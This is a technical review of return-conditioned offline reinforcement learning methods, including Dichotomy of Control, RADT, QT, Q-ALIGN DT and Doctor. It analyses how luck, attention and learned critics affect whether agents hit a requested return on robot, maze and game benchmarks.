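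In CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, the new method had little or no advantage over a decision transformer with a tuned target. The new method completed 96.3% of routes in one benchmark, compared with 96.0% for the decision transformer, and scored 68.5 in another, compared with 70.4. However, tuning the target required test drives, which the new method didn't need.

### Experiments with Dichotomy of Control

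Yang and colleagues first trained each method on 1,000 pulls of the two-armed slot machine, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.5. The return-conditioned policy earned about 0.5 at every $p$, as the Bayes formula predicts, and so did a policy that imitated only the winning pulls. Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible average of $1 - p$. The VAE did about as well for small $p$ but became sensitive to $\beta$ as $p$ approached 0.5.

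The second test was FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a slippery four-by-four grid to reach a goal. The agent moves in the chosen direction with probability $p$ and otherwise slips to either side. At $p = 1/3$, all three directions are equally likely, so choosing a direction only rules out the opposite one. Yang and colleagues collected 100 episodes for each value of $p$ from an agent trained at $p = 1/3$, with an average return of 0.7. To make the data worse, they replaced a fraction $\epsilon$ of the agent's actions with random ones.

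| Random actions in the data | Result |
|---|---|
| 30% | Decision transformer, VAE and Dichotomy of Control performed similarly |
| 50% | Dichotomy of Control did best at all levels of slipperiness |
| 70% | Decision transformer and VAE hardly improved on plain imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably well |

This pattern fits the theory, because luck accounts for a larger share of the successes in poor data. When most recorded actions are good, copying them works whether or not the policy accounts for luck.

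Yang and colleagues also added chance to four simulated-robot tasks (Reacher, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Humanoid) by disturbing the agent's actions with random noise. The strength of the noise rose and fell from step to step but generally increased during the episode. Expert agents trained without noise supplied 1,000 episodes per task. Both the VAE and Dichotomy of Control generally beat the decision transformer. Dichotomy of Control's advantage was clearer on the harder tasks, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. On Reacher, the VAE failed with $\beta = 1$, the value at which its training does not reward it for describing actions.

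In AntMaze, they instead added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the reward on one step in ten. Over 1,000 steps, the total noise has a standard deviation of about 1, which equals the reward for reaching the goal. About 16% of failed episodes would then have a return of 1 or more, so the return doesn't reliably show whether the robot succeeded.

These experiments compare average performance and don't show how close $V(z)$ was to the return the policy achieved. They support the claim that removing luck from $z$ leads to better actions in random environments, but they don't directly test the consistency theorem. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't solve stitching, so it can only target the average returns of behaviours in the data.

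### Later methods

Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Plan Transformer for Trajectory Abstraction*, let the user's requested return determine $z$ directly. Their model learns a prior for $z$ and the probability of each return $y$ given $z$. At run time, it samples from

$$p(z \mid y) \propto p(z)\,p(y \mid z)$$

and keeps the resulting $z$ for the whole episode. This is a precedent for choosing $z$ by a moderate target, although Kong and colleagues report only how high the returns were.

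Kong and colleagues' method has no constraint to keep information about luck out of $z$. It assumes that the episode and its return are independent once $z$ is known. If the states show that a gamble won, $z$ must then contain that information, which is the opposite of what Yang and colleagues require. Kong and colleagues suggest that their flexible, random $z$ may still reduce the problem. Their method scored 0.99 in Connect Four, the same as ESPER. Both scores are so close to the maximum that this test can't separate the two methods, and it doesn't show how their method would handle gambles that skill can't influence.

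Dichotomy of Control needs an explicit constraint because its encoder computes $z$ after the episode, when the results of chance are already known. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) studies agents that learn distinct skills by maximizing the mutual information between a skill $z$ and the states that follow. Because $z$ comes first, the parts of the state that the agent can't control carry no information about which skill it is using, so they contribute nothing to this quantity.

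*CLAW* (2026) applies adversarial training to a similar problem in world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change. These models can use learned descriptions of actions, which may also contain the future itself. *CLAW* measures this leakage by transferring a description to other situations in which the agent took the same action. The score is 0 if the predictions in the new situations are perfect and 1 if the description encodes only the original future. A similar test could show whether $z$ still contains information about luck after training, without relying on the network $f$ used during training.

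A change of opponent is as much a problem for Dichotomy of Control as for ESPER. In their work on ARDT, Tang and colleagues classify both as methods that condition on expected returns. They prove that a policy hits its target if the new opponent replies as the recorded opponent did in episodes labelled with that target. A stronger opponent violates both this condition and Yang and colleagues' assumption about the data, since the opponent's moves are part of the environment.

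Tang and colleagues give the example of a game in which one action guarantees at least 1 point and another guarantees only 0. The opponent in the recorded games played at random, so the second action had the higher average return. A policy that seeks the highest average return therefore chooses the second action, and an opponent who plays well can limit the policy to 0 points. Tang and colleagues tested ESPER but not Dichotomy of Control in this game, though the argument applies to both.

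CART, a 2025 method that handles both opponents and chance, has no learned description $z$. It averages over chance, so it can still favour an action that usually gives a low return. In one variant of its two-stage game, Tang and colleagues raised the rare payoff of the risky action from 15 to 100. The average return against the opponent's best reply is then $0.9 \cdot 5 + 0.1 \cdot 100 = 14.5$, so CART's labels favour this action over one that always returns 8, even though the risky action returns only 5 in nine episodes out of ten.

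## Policies that ignore the requested return

A return-conditioned policy can miss its target even when chance plays no part, because the trained network may barely use the target return it is given. In one test by Tanaka and colleagues, a decision transformer controlling a four-legged robot collected about the same return whatever target the user set.

### Why a network can do without the return

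A return-conditioned policy learns to predict recorded actions, and the return is only one of its inputs. If the state and history already determine the action, the return can't improve the prediction.

Suppose half the recordings show a robot walking, with a return of 20, and the other half show it running, with a return of 80. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps and begins with the robot standing still. At the first step, only the return distinguishes the two gaits, so using it lowers the prediction loss by one bit. From the second step on, the robot's speed and previous action reveal the gait, and the return adds no information. Using the return therefore lowers the average loss by 0.001 bits per step, so a network that ignores it still has an almost perfect training loss.

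At run time, the same network starts to walk or run with equal probability, then continues with that gait. Whether the user asks for a return of 20 or 80, it misses by 60 points half the time, and its average error per episode is 30. Ortega and colleagues' slot-machine imitator similarly got stuck on one arm.

Reading the return at step $t$ lowers the expected loss by at most the conditional mutual information $I(a_t; \hat R_t \mid h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the history up to and including the current state. This is at most the uncertainty that remains about the action once the history is known. A longer memory usually reduces that uncertainty, which weakens the training signal to use the return.

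A policy that hardly responds to its target may also have learned its data correctly. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies policies that imitate the actions from successful episodes, and collecting exactly the target return counts as a success of this kind. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the probability of success after action $a$ if the behaviour policy makes the later choices. Russo defines the action-influence at state $s$ as

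$$\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q(s,a)}{\text{mean of } Q(s,a)}\right)^2,$$

with actions drawn from the behaviour policy. For a perfect learner, this number equals the proportional gain in the success rate from choosing one action in the new way. It is zero if the behaviour policy always took the same action in that state.

In Russo's example, a slot machine has two arms that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the behaviour policy pulls each equally often. The conditioned policy pulls the better arm 50.5% of the time, which raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. A different network could not improve on this under the same training objective.

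Either the data or the network can cause a policy to ignore the requested return. Training a different network on the same data helps identify the cause.

### Attention in a decision transformer

A transformer represents each return, state and action as a token, and the tokens exchange information through attention. The output for token $i$ is a weighted average,

$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1,$$

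where $v_j$ is the information from token $j$. Because the weights sum to one, a large weight on states leaves little for returns.

Tanaka and colleagues examined a decision transformer trained on ant-medium-replay, a dataset recorded while a four-legged robot learned to walk moderately well. The network predicts its next action from a state token, and in the first attention layer that token gave most of its weight to other states and very little to returns.

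They then ran the robot 100 times at each of several targets and plotted the average return-to-go during the episode. If a policy hits its target, this value ends at zero. Here it fell in an almost straight line and finished far below zero for every target. The robot kept collecting reward at about the same rate after reaching the target.

Attention weights alone are weak evidence, because a token with a small weight can still have a large effect if its value vector $v_j$ is large. *Decision ConvFormer* (2023) reports a more direct test on recordings of a mediocre policy for the Hopper robot. Setting all the returns to zero at run time lowered the decision transformer's score only slightly.

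The same paper replaces attention with convolution, which combines the six most recent tokens using weights that stay fixed after training. Returns, states and actions each have their own weights, so putting more weight on one doesn't require putting less on the others. Without the return, this network's score fell by more than 40%. The network clearly depends on the return, but this result doesn't show that it achieves the returns it is asked for.

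### The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer

Tanaka and colleagues' remedy, the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer (RADT), keeps the usual labels and training loss but changes how the return enters the network. It splits the input into a sequence of returns-to-go and a sequence of states and actions. In each layer, attention first operates within the state-action sequence, and two modules then bring in the returns.

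The sequence aligner lets each state or action token attend to the recent returns-to-go and nothing else. The weights still sum to one, but all of them now fall on returns. The module adds the result $z_i$ to the token $x_i$ with a learned scale $\lambda_i$:

$$x_i' = (1 + \lambda_i) \odot z_i + x_i,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The stepwise aligner uses only the return-to-go $g_j$ from the token's own time step. It normalizes the token, then stretches and shifts it by amounts that small networks compute from $g_j$:

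$$x_j' = (1 + \gamma(g_j)) \odot \mathrm{norm}(x_j) + \beta(g_j).$$

The test covered twelve sets of robot recordings and four Atari games. Each had seven target returns, ranging from the bottom 5% to the top 5% of recorded returns. Tanaka and colleagues trained each method three times and ran every trained model for 100 episodes per target on the robots and 10 on Atari.

RADT reduced the absolute error by 44.6% on the robots and 65.5% on Atari, compared with the decision transformer. The paper's introduction gives reductions of 54.9% and 34.4%, but these appear to be the shares of the error that remained. The results for individual tasks imply reductions of about 45% and 69%. The Atari reduction is large mainly because of the game Qbert, where the decision transformer missed the requested return by 184 points on a 100-point scale. Without Qbert, the reduction is about 49%.

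On the robots, the benefit depended on the recordings. The table averages the errors over four robots.

| Recordings | Decision transformer | RADT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training up to a mediocre level | 12.7 | 3.4 | 73% |
| Half mediocre, half expert | 17.3 | 8.9 | 48% |
| Single mediocre policy | 28.5 | 20.0 | 30% |

On ant-medium-replay, RADT reduced the error from the decision transformer's 23.2 to 3.5. The recordings evidently contained enough information to follow the target, but the decision transformer had failed to use it. On HalfCheetah recordings from a single mediocre policy, RADT missed the target by 36.3 points and the decision transformer by 36.9. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to a very lopsided distribution of returns, which is another case of low coverage.

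They also removed parts of RADT to see which mattered. The table below gives each version's average error as a fraction of the decision transformer's. Its robot column covers only the first kind of recording in the table above.

| Version | Robots | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Both aligners | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Stepwise aligner only | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Sequence aligner only | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Sequence aligner without the learned scale | 0.86 | 0.68 |

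The current return-to-go contributes most on the robot tasks, where rewards arrive at every step. Earlier returns matter more on Atari, which Tanaka and colleagues link to the delay between actions and rewards in those games. The learned scale matters a great deal on the robot tasks, because attending only to returns helps little if the network then adds the result at the wrong strength. RADT took 28% longer to train than the decision transformer.

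Yang and Zhang found a smaller benefit when they tested RADT. Its typical miss over nine sets of robot recordings was 18.6, compared with 21.4 for the decision transformer and 17.9 for the convolutional network. RADT beat the decision transformer on eight sets. On the ninth, HalfCheetah recordings made while a policy trained to a mediocre level, RADT missed the requested return by 50.2 and the decision transformer by 30.9. Tanaka and colleagues had reported misses of 1.8 for RADT and 7.2 for the decision transformer on recordings of the same kind.

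Yang and Zhang's wider range of targets may explain much of this reversal, but not all of it. On recordings of a single mediocre HalfCheetah policy, RADT missed its targets by 25.2 and the decision transformer by 29.2, even though the requests covered the same range.

### Two designs that shorten the sequence

Two papers from 2026 also take the return out of the token sequence, mainly to save computation and raise scores. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that only the current return-to-go should matter. Consecutive returns-to-go differ by one reward, $\hat R_t - \hat R_{t+1} = r_t$, so a window of them contains the current return-to-go and the past rewards. If the observations and actions already provide all the information the agent can have about the state, the past rewards are redundant.

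Their transformer therefore takes only observations and actions as input. Just before the network predicts an action, a single linear layer uses the current return-to-go to scale and shift the transformer's output, much like RADT's stepwise aligner. On Hopper recordings from a mediocre policy, the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4, though most of the other gains were much smaller. Removing the old returns from an ordinary decision transformer's input changed its scores by at most 1.5 points. How the current return enters the network therefore seems to matter more than whether the redundant old ones are removed.

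*Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, from largely the same group, merges the returns with the states before or after the transformer. This shortens the sequence by a third and cuts the theoretical inference compute to four ninths of the original. For the walking robots, the best version applied stretching and shifting after the transformer. Its scores are identical to those in the earlier paper, so they add no new evidence.

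However, that version worked poorly on tasks with a robot hand. The network did better when it could attend to the whole window of returns. The paper's explanation is that rewards in these tasks change abruptly, so past rewards carry information about events that the states don't show clearly. This limits the earlier argument that old returns are redundant. The average score rose from 32.2 for the decision transformer to 53.1, but the second figure uses the best of eight variants for each dataset. The best single variant averaged 48.3.

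Both papers measured only peak scores, and *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* used one high target per task, such as 7,200 for Hopper. Neither shows whether the policy would collect less if the user asked for less. A policy's peak score can stay almost the same while the policy gets worse at matching its target. Yang and Zhang removed a small convolution layer from their own model, which also uses a critic. On recordings from mediocre policies, the model's target error rose from 9.2 to 14.2, while its best score fell only from 87.7 to 87.2.

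### Targets outside the data's range

A network that follows its return input closely can fail when the user asks for a return that no recorded episode achieved. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared the decision transformer with the small network of Emmons and colleagues on the Walker robot. On data recorded while an agent trained to a mediocre level, the small network's performance dropped sharply once the target passed a point near the best recorded return, while the decision transformer's stayed stable.

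Nguyen and colleagues suspected that attention let the decision transformer ignore requested returns outside the range of its training data. To test this, they combined each return and its state into a single token, so that the network could no longer weight the two separately. The modified version followed its target much more closely, but its performance deteriorated quickly when the target was outside the data's range. Ignoring the requested return thus makes a decision transformer inaccurate at ordinary targets but prevents its performance from deteriorating at impossible ones.

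They then tried to train this protection into the network. For the top 5% of recorded episodes, their method raises the return-to-go by a random amount, enough to exceed the best return in the data, and still trains the network to predict the recorded action. The network therefore learns to imitate the best recorded behaviour when the requested return is too high. The method also weights high-return episodes more heavily. With an expert's return as the target, the small network's average score over nine datasets rose from 64.6 to 76.5. On one set of HalfCheetah recordings, it rose from −0.4 to 40.4. The policy still falls short of the target, but its performance no longer collapses.

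Policies sometimes extrapolate successfully. Chen and colleagues reported that their decision transformer could do so on the Atari game Seaquest when given targets above the best recorded return. *Decision ConvFormer* found that its convolutional network's scores held up better than the decision transformer's as targets rose beyond the data, even though it relied more on the return. Relying heavily on the return therefore doesn't always lead to collapse. But the comparison measured how high the scores stayed, which is little evidence of how closely they matched the targets.

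A moderate target can also push the policy's input outside the range of the training data. If all rewards are positive, the training data contains no negative return-to-go. A robot that has collected 60 points after a request for 50 has a return-to-go of −10, so the network must extrapolate at the point where the robot should stop collecting points.

### Why these repairs leave luck in place

All these architectures learn from the same labels. Even with unlimited data and a perfect fit, a version of RADT for the gambling game would take the small gamble a third of the time when the target return is 1.

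A policy that uses the requested return correctly can miss it by more than one that ignores it. At a target of 5 in that game, a perfect learner's mean return is off by 10, compared with 7.17 for a network that ignores the request.

The perfect learner collects exactly 5 in half its episodes instead of a sixth. This is consistent with Russo's proof that perfect conditioning never makes the specified success less likely. The proof doesn't limit what happens in the other episodes, where this policy loses 15 points.

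Tanaka and colleagues tested RADT on robots and Atari games that are close to deterministic, so the results don't show how it performs when outcomes depend on chance. Wang and colleagues did test their design on a game that involves chance, simplified 2048, using the same mixture of random and expert games as Paster and colleagues. It won 93% of games, but so did the ordinary decision transformer, which had won only about 60% in the earlier experiments.

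The higher win rate may arise because Wang and colleagues' policies always take the most probable move instead of sampling one. A random player spreads its moves over all four directions, so the most probable move is usually the expert's. In the gambling game, a policy following this rule would take the safe action at a target of 1, but at a target of 5 it would still take the big gamble, the only action that ever returned 5.

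## Using learned value estimates to enforce the target

A critic is a learned estimate of the average return that follows an action. In the gambling game, a well-trained critic gives the safe action a value of 1, the small gamble −2.5 and the big gamble −5. A program that picks the action whose value is closest to the target therefore plays safe at a target of 1 and also at a target of 5, where a policy trained on raw returns takes the big gamble.

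The usual way to train a critic $Q$ is to go through recorded steps, each with a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$, and the next state $s'$ and action $a'$, and minimize

$$\big(r + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)\big)^2.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, gives later rewards slightly less weight. Training with squared error makes the critic predict the mean return, so good and bad luck cancel out. Unlike ESPER, a critic doesn't have to find groups of episodes first. It also doesn't need whole episodes. *ACT* reports that a decision transformer does much worse when its data consists of fragments of 50 or 15 steps, because a fragment's return-to-go is unknown.

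An action's value also depends on what the agent does afterwards. The formula above assumes that the agent then follows the behaviour policy, while other critics assume that it follows the best possible policy. An agent that aims for a moderate return follows neither policy, so even an accurate critic may not predict the return it will get.

### Advantage conditioning and critic guidance

ACT replaces the return-to-go with the advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the value of the state before the agent chooses. At run time, another network predicts the largest advantage in the data for the current state, and the policy takes this prediction as input, so the user can no longer choose a target. ACT reached a 100% win rate in simplified 2048, beating ESPER.

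In principle, a user could get a moderate return by conditioning the policy on a suitable advantage. Ignoring discounting, the policy's expected return exceeds the behaviour policy's by the expected sum of the advantages of its actions. If the behaviour policy averages 50 points over 100 steps, an advantage of 0.1 at every step would raise the average to 60. This works only if the data contain an action with that advantage for every state the agent visits. ACT's experiments include conditioning on a constant, the average of the positive advantages in the data, but they measure only how high the return was.

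Later work has moved further from numerical targets. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) uses advantage conditioning to train a large robot-control model that takes images and language as input. *ALIGN* (2026) points out that this model receives only a positive or negative label.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, kept the target. The critic in their method, CGDT, predicts the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the return after an action. For a recorded action $a$ with return-to-go $R$, the policy's action $\hat a$ has the loss

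$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \alpha\, w \left(\frac{R - \mu(\hat a)}{\sigma(\hat a)}\right)^2.$$

The second term favours actions whose average return is close to the requested return. The weight $w$ can be larger for shortfalls than for overshoots, which helps a user who wants a high return but biases the policy upwards at moderate targets.

In the slot-machine example with two arms, CGDT earned close to the best possible average, while the decision transformer did not. On robot recordings, CGDT's returns followed six targets more closely than the decision transformer's did.

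But dividing by $\sigma$ can undo the benefit. CGDT's motivating example, the choice between a 1% chance of 100 points and a certain 10, shows how. At a target of 100, the lottery's mean of 1 is 99 points short, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the ratio is about 10. The certain action is 90 points short with a standard deviation near zero, so its ratio is far larger. The loss is therefore lower for the lottery, the choice the critic was supposed to prevent. This problem doesn't appear in the slot machine example because both arms have the same variance, $p(1-p)$.

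### Policies that follow the critic's gradient

A simpler way to use a critic is to reward the policy for choosing actions with high values. QT, the method with good peak scores but poor control on the Walker robot, does this by subtracting a multiple of the critic's value from the decision transformer's loss (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2024, *Q-value Regularized Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*). At run time, QT tries several target returns and takes the proposed action with the highest value, so it isn't designed to hit a particular target.

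A one-step game shows what this does to control. Suppose the agent chooses a number $v$ between 0 and 10 and receives $v$ points, and the recordings cover the whole range. Plain imitation chooses $v = g$ at a target of $g$. With QT's extra term, the loss is $(v - g)^2 - \eta v$, and its minimum is at

$$v = g + \tfrac{\eta}{2}.$$

With $\eta = 4$, the agent collects 2 points too many at every target up to 8.

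*Adaptive $Q$-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related method, QCS, which multiplies the critic's term by the gap between the best return and the episode's own return. Low-return episodes therefore get the strongest push towards high values, although these episodes teach the policy how to collect little. In the one-step game, the loss becomes $(v-g)^2 - \lambda(10-g)v$. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent collects 5 points at a target of 0 and 10 points at a target of 10, so the user can no longer get returns in the lower half of the range.

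Yang and Zhang measured the effect on nine sets of recordings of the Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah robots. The scores below are averages over these sets. Most of the peak scores come from each method's original paper, while Yang and Zhang measured the target errors themselves.

| Method | Peak score | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| Convolutional network | 82.2 | 17.9 |
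| QT | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 95.2 | 9.0 |

QT and QCS had larger target errors than the decision transformer on seven of the nine datasets. The exceptions were two HalfCheetah datasets on which all three methods did badly. Q-ALIGN DT, Yang and Zhang's own method, did best on both target error and peak score, so a method can reach a high peak score and still follow the requested return. The larger errors of QT and QCS come from pushing every action towards a high value, whatever return the user requested.

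### Q-ALIGN DT

Q-ALIGN DT uses the critic only to compare actions. During training, the program adds a random amount $\delta$ to the requested return and checks whether the critic's value moves in the same direction. Let $\hat a$ be the policy's action for the original request and $\hat a^\delta$ its action for the changed one. The alignment loss is

$$L_{\text{align}} = \sum_i \mathbb{I}_i\,\big|Q(s_i, \hat a_i^\delta) - Q(s_i, \hat a_i)\big|,$$

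where $\mathbb{I}_i$ is 1 if the value moved in the wrong direction and 0 otherwise. Suppose the program raises a request from 50 to 70. If the critic's value falls from 51 to 48, the loss is 3. If the value rises, the loss is 0, however small or large the rise. Training treats $Q(s_i, \hat a_i)$ as fixed and corrects only the action for the changed request.

The total loss is $L_{\text{SL}} + \lambda L_{\text{align}}$, where $L_{\text{SL}}$ is the squared error in predicting the recorded states and actions. The critic is trained alongside the policy. Its update uses the action the policy would take next if the requested return were higher by a fixed amount, so the critic learns about better behaviour than the recordings show on average.

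This continued training matters most at low targets. When Yang and Zhang froze the critic after its initial training, the error on recordings of mediocre policies rose from 9.2 to 28.0. The robots collapsed within the first few steps at low targets, and their returns stayed near zero until the requested return passed a threshold. A near-zero offset caused the same failure. A larger offset generally raised the peak score but slightly increased the target error, so the method still has some trade-off between the two.

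Yang and Zhang also tested the alignment loss and their network's convolution layer separately. The layer alone reduced the decision transformer's average error from 21.4 to 19.3, the loss alone reduced it to 12.8, and the two together to 9.1.

These averages combine two improvements. Yang and Zhang spread their targets evenly from about 0 to 100, and a policy can't hit targets above its best return $P$. Even if it hits every target up to $P$ and then stays at $P$, its root-mean-square error is

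$$\sqrt{\frac{(100 - P)^3}{300}}.$$

On HalfCheetah recordings from a mediocre policy, the decision transformer's best return is 42.6. Even if it matched every target up to that return, its error would be 25.1, because it would miss the higher targets. Its measured error was 29.2, close to the 29.8 of a policy that collects 42.6 at every target. Q-ALIGN DT's best return is 65.3. Matching every target up to that return would leave an error of 11.8, and its measured error was 12.4. Q-ALIGN DT therefore seems to follow the target well up to about 65, but most of the drop in error comes from its higher best return.

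On HalfCheetah recordings that mix mediocre and expert behaviour, both methods can reach most of the range, so the drop in error from 19.8 to 1.2 is much clearer evidence of better control. But RADT, which has no critic, had smaller errors than Q-ALIGN DT on two of the three sets of Hopper recordings.

### An increasing curve can still miss the diagonal

The alignment loss has no term that compares the achieved return with the requested one. If a policy always collects half of the requested return, its actions are in the right order and the loss is zero. The loss is also zero for a policy that ignores the target, because the critic's value then doesn't change with the target. Only $L_{\text{SL}}$ ties a particular target to a particular level of performance, through the recorded returns.

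The random changes are also very large. For Hopper, $\delta$ has a standard deviation of 10,000 points, while the benchmark's returns range from about −20 to 3,234. About three quarters of the changes are larger than that whole range, so most comparisons involve a requested return far outside the data.

When a policy's achieved return rises with the requested return but doesn't match it, a user can calibrate the requests. In a separate experiment, Yang and Zhang did this with a policy trained on ordinary HalfCheetah recordings to make the robot run at specified speeds. They tried 40 return requests near each end of the speed range, then interpolated between the best ones. The policy did far better than a decision transformer calibrated in the same way. Calibration is useful, but it requires the user to measure what the policy achieves before trusting the target.

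Ordering can sometimes help with luck. In the gambling game, a policy trained on raw returns takes the big gamble at a target of 5 and gets a lower average return than at a target of 1. An accurate critic's estimates reflect this reversal, and the alignment loss pushes the policy towards the safe action. The imitation loss still favours the big gamble, because every recorded episode with a return of 5 includes it, so the result depends on $\lambda$.

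In the slot-machine example with $p = 0.1$, the alignment loss changes nothing at the recorded targets. The ordinary policy already earns more at a target of 1 than at a target of 0, although it still pulls the poor arm half the time when the target is 1.

### What the theory supports

Yang and Zhang argue that ordering reduces the target error because it reduces the number of policies that could be learned. They start from the finite-data bound of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, in which the error grows with the fourth root of $\log|\Pi|$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of possible policies. By their count, ordering reduces this logarithm by a factor of about 4 when there are 1,000 actions and 1,000 target levels. Because of the fourth root, this lowers the bound by only about 30%, much less than the improvement in their experiments.

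The bound in the main part of their paper omits coverage as well as the chance term. With coverage included, the bound is 100 times larger for a target that occurs in 1 of 1,000 episodes than for one that occurs in 1 of 10, other things being equal. Ordering the actions changes neither the coverage factor nor the chance term.

Another of their theorems, Theorem 5.2, concerns very large targets. If the target exceeds every recorded return, the imitation loss has no examples to match, so only the ordering matters. The policy must then choose an action at least as good, by the critic's estimate, as every recorded action in that state:

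$$\pi(s, z) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a) \quad \text{as } z \to \infty.$$

The proof assumes a fixed critic and data that contain every action in every state. Under these assumptions, a policy asked for an impossible return chooses the action that the critic values most. In the gambling game, the policy would take the safe action if asked for 6, but might still take the big gamble if asked for 5.

Yang and Zhang present this as an advantage because the policy doesn't behave erratically when the user asks for too much. It is less desirable for a user who chose a target to limit the agent. A moderate target can also become impossible during an episode. If a robot stumbles and has too few steps left to earn the remaining return, its return-to-go exceeds any return in the data from that state, and the policy may switch to maximizing. The policy then also favors actions whose value the critic overestimates.

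### Checking each action's value before taking it

Pei and colleagues compare the critic's value with the target directly. For a history $h$, a target $g$ and an action $a$, they define the value-level error as

$$\mathcal{E}(h, g; a) = |g - Q^*(h,a)|,$$

where $Q^*$ is the expected return if the agent takes $a$ and then makes the best later choices among the actions that the critic can evaluate reliably. Their method, Doctor, trains one transformer both to propose actions and to estimate their values. At each step, the program does the following:

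1. It draws 300 targets at random from an interval around $g$ that extends 5% of the highest recorded return in each direction.
2. The policy proposes an action for each of these targets.
3. The critic estimates the value of each proposed action.
4. The agent takes the action whose estimated value is closest to $g$.
5. After a reward $r$, the new target is $(g - r)/\gamma$.

Pei and colleagues prove that the value-level error is at most $\rho + 2\epsilon$, where $\rho$ is the distance from the target to the closest true value among the proposed actions and $\epsilon$ is the critic's largest error on them. To see why $\epsilon$ counts twice, suppose the target is 50 and two actions have true values of 50 and 54. If the critic overestimates the first by 2 and underestimates the second by 2, both appear to be worth 52. The agent may then take the second action and miss the target by 4. More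 proposals reduce $\rho$, but they don't make the critic more accurate.

If every proposed action has a value below the target, the rule picks the one with the highest value. Doctor therefore also maximizes value when the target is unattainable, but only among the actions it proposes.

The table gives the average absolute target error on recordings of mediocre policies, over three training runs.

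| Robot | Without value check | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 26.2 | 16.2 |
| Hopper | 12.9 | 10.4 |
| Walker | 28.6 | 12.0 |

The improvement on Hopper is smaller than the variation between runs. In another test, Pei and colleagues removed the best episodes from Hopper and Walker recordings and compared achieved with requested returns. Doctor's returns were closer to the requested ones than those of a decision transformer or a similar transformer without the value check. With only two proposals per step, Doctor behaved much like an ordinary return-conditioned policy, and its accuracy improved as the number of proposals rose to 300.

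In single runs in a maze, requests for 10, 40 and 80 points brought returns of 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2. Higher requests brought higher returns, but the return exceeded the lowest request by almost 28 points. Every position in this maze gives some reward, so a return of 10 points may have been impossible.

A small value-level error at one step doesn't guarantee a small error over the episode, because $Q^*$ assumes the agent will maximize from the next step on. Suppose an agent can collect 0 or 1 point at each of ten steps and the user asks for 5. At the first step, collecting the point has a value of 10 and declining it 9, so the agent declines. With an exact critic and both actions available, it collects nothing for five steps and then takes every remaining point. The total is exactly 5, but missing a single point in the second half would leave the agent short. Yang and Zhang noticed that their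 policy can also postpone collecting its return until late in the episode.

Chance makes this mismatch worse. Suppose the first action leads with equal probability to an empty room or to a room with two doors, which give returns of 5 and 10. The action's value is $0.5 \cdot 0 + 0.5 \cdot 10 = 5$, so its value-level error at a target of 5 is zero. But if the agent reaches the room with the doors, it takes the one that returns 5, because that matches its target. Its average return is 2.5, half of what the user requested. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds cover single decisions and don't control how chance and critic errors accumulate.

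### When the critic itself is unreliable

Doctor's critic doesn't average over chance in the usual way. It uses expectile regression, as ARDT does, but leans towards high returns, with a weight $\nu$ of 0.7 to 0.9 on underestimates and $1 - \nu$ on overestimates. The aim is to estimate the value of good later choices, but the loss can't distinguish a good choice from good luck. In the gambling game with $\nu = 0.8$, the big gamble's learned value is

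$$0.8 \cdot 5 + 0.2 \cdot (-15) = 1.$$

This equals the value of the safe action, even though the gamble loses 5 points on average. At a target of 1, Doctor would have no basis for choosing the safe action over the gamble. ACT's critic has a similar setting, which ACT keeps at 0.5, the ordinary average, in its tests that involve chance.

Critics also work less well when rewards are rare. Yang and Zhang measured the rank correlation between their critic's values and the returns that followed (a correlation of 1 means the two are in the same order). It was 0.94 on one set of Hopper recordings but only 0.36 and 0.26 on two sets from AntMaze, where the robot gets a reward only at the goal. In *ACT*'s tests, when the whole reward came at the end of the episode, ACT averaged 81.7 and an ordinary decision transformer, which needs no critic, averaged 88.0.

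Few of these experiments test whether a policy achieves its target return when outcomes are partly random. The robot tasks behind Q-ALIGN DT's error figures are deterministic, as *ACT* notes. ACT's tests on 2048 and on robots with noisy actions did involve randomness, as did CGDT's slot-machine test, but they measured only performance, not how closely the return matched the target.

Pei and colleagues varied the target in EpiCare, a random environment that simulates medical treatment. They asked for 40% and 80% of the highest recorded return. Compared with plain imitation, Doctor's average return was 22% higher at the lower target and 65% higher at the higher one. Harmful events fell by 52% at the lower target and 40% at the higher one, so the lower target also brought more cautious treatment. The decision transformer hardly responded to the change in target. These results show that the target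 influenced Doctor's treatment, but Pei and colleagues don't report how close the returns came to the two targets. The critic in this test used $\nu = 0.8$, the setting that makes the big gamble look as good as the safe action.

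## Choosing the target and checking what it delivers

If a policy averages 50 points when asked for 70, a user who wants an average of 50 should ask for 70. Calibration means testing the trained policy at several targets and choosing the one whose measured average return is closest to what the user wants. This requires test episodes but no retraining.

### Calibration with test episodes

Let $m(z) = \mathbb{E}[G_z]$ be the policy's average return at target $z$. The average return over $n$ test episodes estimates $m(z)$ with standard error $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of their returns. About 95% of the time, $m(z)$ lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

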